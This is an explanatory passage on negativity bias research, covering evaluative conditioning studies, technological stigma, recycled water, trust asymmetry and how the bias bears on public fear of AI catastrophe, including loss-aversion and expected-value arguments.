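Rozin and Royzman thought people describe bad things in more varied ways partly because threats call for more varied responses. In *Negativity bias, positivity bias, and valence asymmetries*, Unkelbach, Alves and Koch (2020) offer an explanation based on the environment, in which they argue good things are more frequent and more alike than bad ones. Many qualities are good only within a narrow range, and both too little and too much are bad. Baths at the right temperature are much alike, for example, while bad ones can be freezing or scalding.

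People treat words much as this account predicts. When they arrange words by similarity, they put positive words closer together than negative ones. They are quicker to recognise a positive word as positive than a negative word as negative, but worse at telling which positive words they have seen before. Even an observer with no negativity bias would need more categories for bad things than for good things if there were more kinds of bad things.

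In the politician experiments of Jablonska and colleagues, however, people distinguished more between good candidates than between bad ones. The candidates with totals of +24 and +48 differed by almost one standard deviation in their resemblance to an ideal politician, while those with −24 and −48 differed by less than a fifth of one. A little badness seems to have lowered ratings almost as much as a lot, which resembles dose insensitivity. But the bad candidates already scored only 0 or 1 out of 10, so the worse of the two could hardly score any lower. The experiment also measured degrees of badness, while Unkelbach and colleagues are concerned with kinds. Voters might see two politicians as equally unacceptable and still describe their faults differently.

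People also have less reason to compare options they have rejected. *Why do valence asymmetries emerge in value learning?* presents a computer model that learns from its errors and usually chooses the option with the highest estimated value. The model treats wins and losses alike, but because of how it chooses, it estimates the differences between losing options less accurately than those between winning options, as people do.

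### Learning what to like

According to the environmental account, bad things have more effect only because they are rare. Experiments on evaluative conditioning, in which people learn to like or dislike something from what it appears with, usually present good and bad items equally often. If the account is correct, these experiments should show no negativity bias.

Sperlich reported work with Unkelbach on this prediction in a doctoral thesis, *A Dual-Force Perspective on Evaluative Conditioning* (2024), and the two published the work as an article in 2025. They first reanalysed a 2010 meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations for bad pairings (59 studies) and 0.33 for good pairings (56 studies), but the difference was not statistically significant.

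They then varied how often good and bad items appeared. In the first experiment, participants spun a wheel of fortune 120 times and saw a coloured shape next to each result. Some won 96 times and failed to win 24 times, and for the others it was the reverse. Four shapes appeared with the common result and a fifth with the rare one. Each shape appeared 24 times, so all five were equally familiar. Participants then rated the shapes from −2 to +2. Later experiments used outright losses or pictures of animals.

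| Results or pictures | Participants kept | Shape with good item: rare / common | Shape with bad item: rare / common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning or not winning | 70 | 1.36 / 0.77 | −0.79 / −0.68 |
| Winning or losing | 135 | 0.95 / 0.70 | −0.91 / −0.61 |
| Winning or losing, or animals | 192 | 0.97 / 0.65 | −0.58 / −0.16 |
| Dogs | 189 | 0.74 / 0.36 | −0.17 / −0.01 |

Rare items had more effect every time, whether they were good or bad. Participants may have learned more from rare events, or they may have compared each shape with the others in their condition. The rare good items and the common bad ones both belonged to the mostly bad condition, and participants in that condition gave higher ratings to everything. A neutral shape might have helped to separate these explanations, but Sperlich and Unkelbach left one out because its ratings could reflect participants' mood or guesses.

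The effect is also fragile. In the first experiment it was significant only when participants who admitted to poor concentration were excluded. Two further experiments, each with 200 people and fewer trials, did not produce a significant effect. Sperlich and Unkelbach's conference summary, *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, reports 785 participants in their first set of studies, more than the 586 in the table. In a second set, 1,200 people judged groups in which either one or four members had appeared with something good or bad. One member had as much effect as four, but neither bad nor good had a stronger effect overall.

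Rozin and Royzman's evidence about learning was different because it came from studies of nausea and taste in animals. They thought the bias was probably "a built-in predisposition" that protects against deadly threats. An ugly dog on a screen is not a deadly threat, and Sperlich accepts that disgust may still produce a strong negativity bias in learning. The new results therefore limit how widely the claim applies. They also fit Rozin and Royzman's prediction that good outcomes should have more force where bad ones are common.

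*Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* appeared in March 2026 in *Personality and Social Psychology Review*, the journal that published the 2001 paper. It sets out the evolutionary and environmental explanations formally, and proposes calling them "valence-driven" and "distinctiveness-driven". People think more about a bad thing because it is bad, according to the valence-driven explanation, or because it stands out, according to the distinctiveness-driven one. If the second is right, they would think as much about a good thing that stood out equally. The article also argues that some explanations depend on an unstated assumption about how likely people are to encounter a thing. This matters in the computer game, for example, because players learn nothing more about an object once they avoid it.

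### Do the terms keep their meaning?

Corns's more basic objection is that "bad", "good" and "strong" change meaning from one study to the next. Baumeister and colleagues count both slower and faster processing of bad information as signs of its strength. If both results support the claim, neither tests it well. The meaning of "good" is also unclear. A colleague's detailed criticism of a draft, for example, is useful but unpleasant to read. In a 1990 learning study that Baumeister and colleagues cite, the "good" item was a sugary substance that participants said tasted unpleasant.

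The claim also shifts between events and feelings. Sometimes a strong emotion is evidence that a bad event had a large effect, and sometimes the emotion is itself the bad thing whose effects the researchers measure. Corns thinks factors other than badness, such as how informative or unexpected the event is, can explain many of the results.

Corns mainly criticizes the review by Baumeister and colleagues, and the criticism applies less to Rozin and Royzman, whose four forms of negativity bias are separate claims, each with its own definition of what makes the bad stronger. Their murder survey also gave them an answer to the point about information and surprise, since students judged that a single heroic rescue came nowhere near making up for a killing. But that answer assumes that heroism is as rare and revealing as murder, and nobody measured how surprising or revealing the students found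 either act.

### How later authors cite the paper

The slogan "bad is stronger than good" comes from a review by Baumeister and colleagues, which, according to Corns, current work cites more often than any other review. Arioli and colleagues use it as a heading and do not cite Rozin and Royzman. Those who cite the 2001 paper include social psychologists, sociologists and researchers on political judgment, and they differ in how much of its argument they keep.

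Jablonska and colleagues keep much of the paper's detail. They mention potency and dominance, treat differentiation as a separate claim with its own explanation, and note that positive words are more frequent than negative ones. Sperlich quotes the paper on cockroaches and on built-in predispositions, and uses its point that bad events are rarer than good ones. But when introducing the negativity bias in conditioning, Sperlich lists the paper among reviews supporting the general claim that bad is stronger than good, without mentioning the four forms of the bias.

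In *Negative emotions concentrate while positive emotions diffuse in football fan rivalries*, Grund (2026) surveys 36,223 German football fans and finds that, on average, a club's supporters concentrate their hatred on fewer clubs than their affection. Grund cites Rozin and Royzman for the idea that negative information gets more attention and deeper processing, but mentions neither the four forms nor the exceptions. The other reference for this idea is a 1998 paper on willpower by Baumeister and colleagues, apparently cited in place of their 2001 review.

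## Judging dangerous technologies, from nuclear waste to AI

Rozin and Royzman did not discuss artificial intelligence or technological catastrophe. They came closest in one sentence of their passage on purity, where they wrote that people will pay much more to cut a risk from 0.5% to zero than from 1% to 0.5%. In the study they cited, people ranked plans for cleaning up hazardous waste but did not pay for them.

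### Hazardous waste

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, surveyed 433 American legislators, judges, economists, environmentalists, specialists in waste policy, and oil and chemical executives. One question described two leaking landfills that caused eight cases of cancer a year in a city of two million people and four in a city of one million. Respondents ranked three ways of spending a limited budget: halve the cases in both cities, concentrate on the larger city, or remove the smaller city's risk and reduce the larger city's slightly.

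In one version of the question, every plan prevented six cases a year, and 18% of respondents ranked complete clean-up of the smaller site best. This is weak evidence of a preference for zero risk, since random ranking would have put that plan first about a third of the time. In the other version, complete clean-up prevented only five cases, which made it the worst plan by that measure, but 42% did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first. Economists and waste specialists showed the bias least often. Some respondents may have assumed that a clean site would need no further monitoring, and Baron and colleagues accept that a postal questionnaire cannot show people's reasons.

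Two other questions are relevant to contamination. When the waste lay far from any settlement and could not harm people, 17% of all respondents and 40% of the environmentalists still wanted the company to clean it up whatever the cost, though some may have been thinking of wildlife. But when a cancer-causing chemical was in the drinking water of two towns, dumped by a company in one and naturally occurring in the other, over 90% of respondents gave the towns equal priority, so the chemical's industrial origin did not make it worse in their view.

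### Technological stigma

Other researchers have found stronger reactions to industrial hazards. In technological stigma, people see a technology, place or product as tainted and avoid it more than its measured risk explains. Rozin wrote a chapter on stigma for Flynn, Slovic and Kunreuther's *Risk, Media and Stigma* (2001), a collection on public resistance to modern technology.

Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994), in *Stigma Happens*, describe what happened after radioactive caesium contaminated children in the Brazilian city of Goiânia. Hotels elsewhere in Brazil refused guests from the city, pilots refused to carry them, and people stoned cars from the region. This resembles contagion, because people treated residents as tainted even if they had never touched the caesium. However, radioactive dust does spread by contact, and a hotel clerk could not tell who was carrying it. Caution could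 therefore explain why hotels refused guests, but it hardly explains why people stoned cars.

Stigma can also be expensive. In 1989, millions of American shoppers stopped buying apples for fear that Alar, a chemical that growers used, caused cancer. Wholesale prices fell by about a third. But shoppers could easily switch to another fruit, so someone could avoid apples without overestimating the danger.

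Slovic and colleagues were replying to Metz, a researcher who doubted that a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada would harm the local economy. Metz pointed out that people kept living near nuclear sites and that Las Vegas was still growing. Slovic and colleagues answered that many people cannot easily move and that Las Vegas might have grown even faster without the plan. Both points are reasonable, but the second means that growth alone cannot settle whether the store would do harm. Their own research, sponsored by the State of Nevada, had never produced a specific forecast of losses from the store.

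Rozin and Royzman cite a survey that asked people about attending conventions. 23% said they would avoid a place near a storage site for high-level nuclear waste, but only about 3% would avoid one near a reactor. This may be because waste seems more contaminating than a power station, or because people were already used to reactors.

Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) point out in *Coping with Stigma* that shunning can also reduce risk, as when customers avoid restaurants with poor hygiene. To show that a stigma is excessive, researchers have to compare the reaction with the actual danger, which is easier for drinking water than for an unbuilt nuclear waste store.

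### Recycled water

Modern treatment can turn sewage into water purer than ordinary tap water. Rozin, Haddad and colleagues asked 2,680 adults in five American metropolitan areas, mostly at railway stations, whether they would drink recycled water that was certified safe (*Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water*, 2015). About 49% said yes, 38% were uncertain and 13% said no.

Around 400 of these people also rated their willingness to drink various kinds of water from 0 to 10. Tap water averaged 6.98, but pure water made by boiling, evaporating and condensing sewage averaged only 5.04. Among those who had refused recycled water, the purified sewage averaged 1.26 and tap water 5.31. On another form of the questionnaire, 26% of 380 people agreed that no treatment could ever make recycled water good enough for them to want to use. Even among those who had said they would drink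 it, 19% agreed.

The response was somewhat sensitive to dose. Raw sewage had an average rating of 0.46, while one part of sewage in a thousand parts of spring water averaged 3.07, slightly more than sewage that had passed through fine filters. People also rated water higher the more thoroughly it had been treated, but the questions came in roughly that order, which may have encouraged this pattern.

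In a second study, 432 students rated their discomfort at sipping different kinds of water, from 0 to 100. They gave an average rating of 36 to wastewater filtered so that only water molecules passed through, compared with 19 for tap water. The best predictor of discomfort with the filtered wastewater was how uneasy students felt about a washed and sterilised glass that had held water tainted by cyanide, a cockroach, a murderer or HIV (a correlation of 0.52). This supports the contagion explanation, but both measures concern drinking water after purification, so anyone who doubts that purification works would score high on both.

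### Losing trust and gaining it

Doubts about purification may come from distrust of the people who carry it out. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) described research on nuclear power in which bad events reduced people's trust much more than good events increased it. He called this the asymmetry principle. He attributed conflicts over risk to a form of democracy in which technological and social changes steadily destroy trust, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality.

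The asymmetry could be reasonable for the same reason that one lie can outweigh several truthful statements. Careful and careless operators both have many days without an accident, so a concealed leak is much stronger evidence about an operator than a day when nothing goes wrong.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested another explanation with a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Again, bad events affected trust more than good ones. But most of the British public opposed this food, and opponents might accept bad news about it and dismiss good news because of what they already believed. With enough opponents in a sample, the average would show an asymmetry even if nobody had a negativity bias.

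Most of the result arose because people with clear views for or against the food interpreted events to fit those views. Among people with intermediate views, bad events still had more effect than good ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. The asymmetry has appeared repeatedly, but negativity bias may account for it mainly among the undecided.

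### The charge against fear of AI

*How 'Negativity Bias' Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Its author argues that negativity bias "connects all the different facets of AI doomism". On this view, anxious ancestors survived more often than relaxed ones, but their wariness is less helpful in a safe and wealthy society. The author accepts that worry helps people plan and that AI will disrupt many jobs, but wants society to manage the change rather than try to stop it.

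The post conflates two different ideas. Its author defines negativity bias as a tendency to look for problems "whether they exist or not", which is about what people notice and believe. But in the supporting quotation, the economist Adam Smith says that pain affects people more than pleasure does. That is close to what Rozin and Royzman call potency, and it does not imply that people imagine dangers. The post's examples of harm are also mostly about lost work, so they help little in judging whether AI could cause human extinction.

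Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, put more of the blame on poor education about AI and on media coverage. They call the threat of a complete takeover low because skilled forecasters had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%. But a risk can be large even when its probability is low. With about eight billion people alive, even those old figures amount to an expected 30 million and 240 million deaths.

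The computer scientist Andrew Ng offers a different psychological explanation in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He thinks some experts exaggerate the danger of AI because doing so brings attention, investment or regulation that burdens their competitors, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. But he also says that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the substance matter most.

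Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far more intelligent than humans would probably destroy humanity. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, they say they are much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, new drugs and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. If a general tendency to dwell on the bad had produced their view of AI, it should have made them gloomy about these too. This is reasonable evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares, though it relies on their own description of themselves and does little to explain why other people fear AI.

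They also reject judging the future by counting gloomy and hopeful stories. Their example is a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Someone could write hundreds of stories in which this happens, but it would still be very unlikely unless powerful people or machines were trying to bring it about. They think a good future with superintelligent AI is a similarly narrow target, because developers have little control over what such an AI would aim for.

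The whale example shows why counting stories is a poor method, but not that a good future is as narrow a target as eight purple whales. Developers are also at least trying to reach a good future. Judging whether they can requires evidence about AI, not about negativity bias.

### How bad and how likely

Anyone deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology has to consider both how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is. Suppose that going ahead has a 90% chance of an outcome worth +100 and a 10% chance of one worth −500, while holding back is worth 0. The expected value of going ahead is 90 − 50, or +40. If losses count double, it becomes 90 − 100, or −10, so holding back is the better choice even though the probabilities are the same.

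The decision changes once losses count 1.8 times as much as gains. The meta-analyses of loss aversion found averages both above and below that figure, and mostly covered stakes far smaller than a technological disaster. Rejecting the technology also doesn't show that someone gives losses extra weight, because a person who weighed gains and losses equally would reject it too if they thought the chance of disaster was above about 17%.

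Loss aversion does not always favour caution, because people may already be counting on the benefits. If they regard the +100 as theirs, holding back feels like a certain loss of 100, success feels like no change, and disaster feels like a loss of 600.

| How the person counts | Going ahead | Holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses equally | +40 | 0 | Go ahead |
| Losses double, starting from the present | −10 | 0 | Hold back |
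| Losses double, already counting on the benefits | −120 | −200 | Go ahead |

In the last row every change is a loss or neutral, so doubling the losses cannot alter which choice is better. Rozin and Royzman describe a related finding that people take more risks when the certain option is described as losing 400 out of 600 lives than when it is described as saving 200, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Campaigners could therefore use the same bias to oppose AI, by describing it as a threat to what people have, or to support it, by describing a delay as the loss of future cures.

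### Are warnings easier to believe?

Rozin and Royzman's four forms of negativity bias mainly concern how people evaluate and respond to good and bad things. Someone who claims that people overestimate the probability of an AI disaster needs separate evidence about how likely people think one is.

The most relevant evidence comes from Siegrist and Cvetkovich's *Better Negative than Positive?* (2001). In their first study, people trusted research that found a health risk more than research that found little risk, whether or not the source was credible. In the second, confidence in the results rose with the size of the risk they indicated. In the third, people had more confidence in animal tests that suggested a food additive was harmful to humans than in tests that suggested it was harmless. Siegrist and Cvetkovich think this bias may be one reason people fear so many hazards of modern life.

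Some of this extra confidence may be justified, because showing that something is safe is often harder than showing that it is dangerous. If an additive harms one rat in a hundred, a test on 50 rats will find no harm about 60% of the time. Similarly, an AI model's good behavior in a short safety test provides only limited reassurance. To isolate a bias, an experiment would need to present warnings and reassurances backed by equally strong evidence.

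People may also ignore probability without misjudging it. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people's concern hardly changes even if the probability of harm changes greatly. He cites experiments involving electric shocks and arsenic. This resembles dose insensitivity, but with a small chance instead of a small contact. It could explain why someone is as frightened by a 0.1% chance of an AI disaster as by a 10% chance. But Sunstein describes people focusing on how good or bad an outcome is, so a vivid hope could have the same effect, as when an investor thinks only of the wealth that AI might create.

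### Irreversible losses

Giving losses extra weight is clearly a mistake when a person can recover from them and faces many similar choices. A company that could survive any number of losses would gain 4,000 on average by accepting 100 separate bets like the one above. If it counted losses double and judged each bet alone, it would reject them all and gain nothing. But if a single loss would close the company, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten bets. The payoff from one bet may not include the value of avoiding such a loss.

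Extinction is the extreme case, as death is in Rozin and Royzman's evolutionary argument. People have good reason to add something for the lost future if the −500 covers only the immediate harm, but if it already includes that future, doubling it counts the same loss twice.

Irreversibility can also justify waiting, even for someone with no bias. Suppose a delay would reveal for certain whether the technology would cause a disaster. Developers could then go ahead only in the 90% of cases that end well, which would raise the expected value from +40 to +90. The delay would be worthwhile if the loss from waiting were less than 50. In practice, research rarely gives a certain answer, and delay can also do irreversible harm, such as when patients die before a new treatment arrives.

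### Optimism about danger

People can also take dangers too lightly. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein reported that American students, on average, thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer various misfortunes and more likely to enjoy good fortune. For some rare misfortunes, most people really are safer than average because a small group bears most of the risk. This optimism may not apply to an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, since nobody could expect to be safer than their neighbours.

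Research on how easily examples come to mind is more relevant to unfamiliar risks. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) argue that people may take excessive precautions when they can easily recall similar events, but may do too little when they cannot. Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, which should make people less likely to take precautions, although films about hostile robots give them imaginary examples to recall.

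Steeper negative gradients could also make people too relaxed about a disaster that seems decades away and much more frightened as it gets closer, even if their estimate of its probability never changes.
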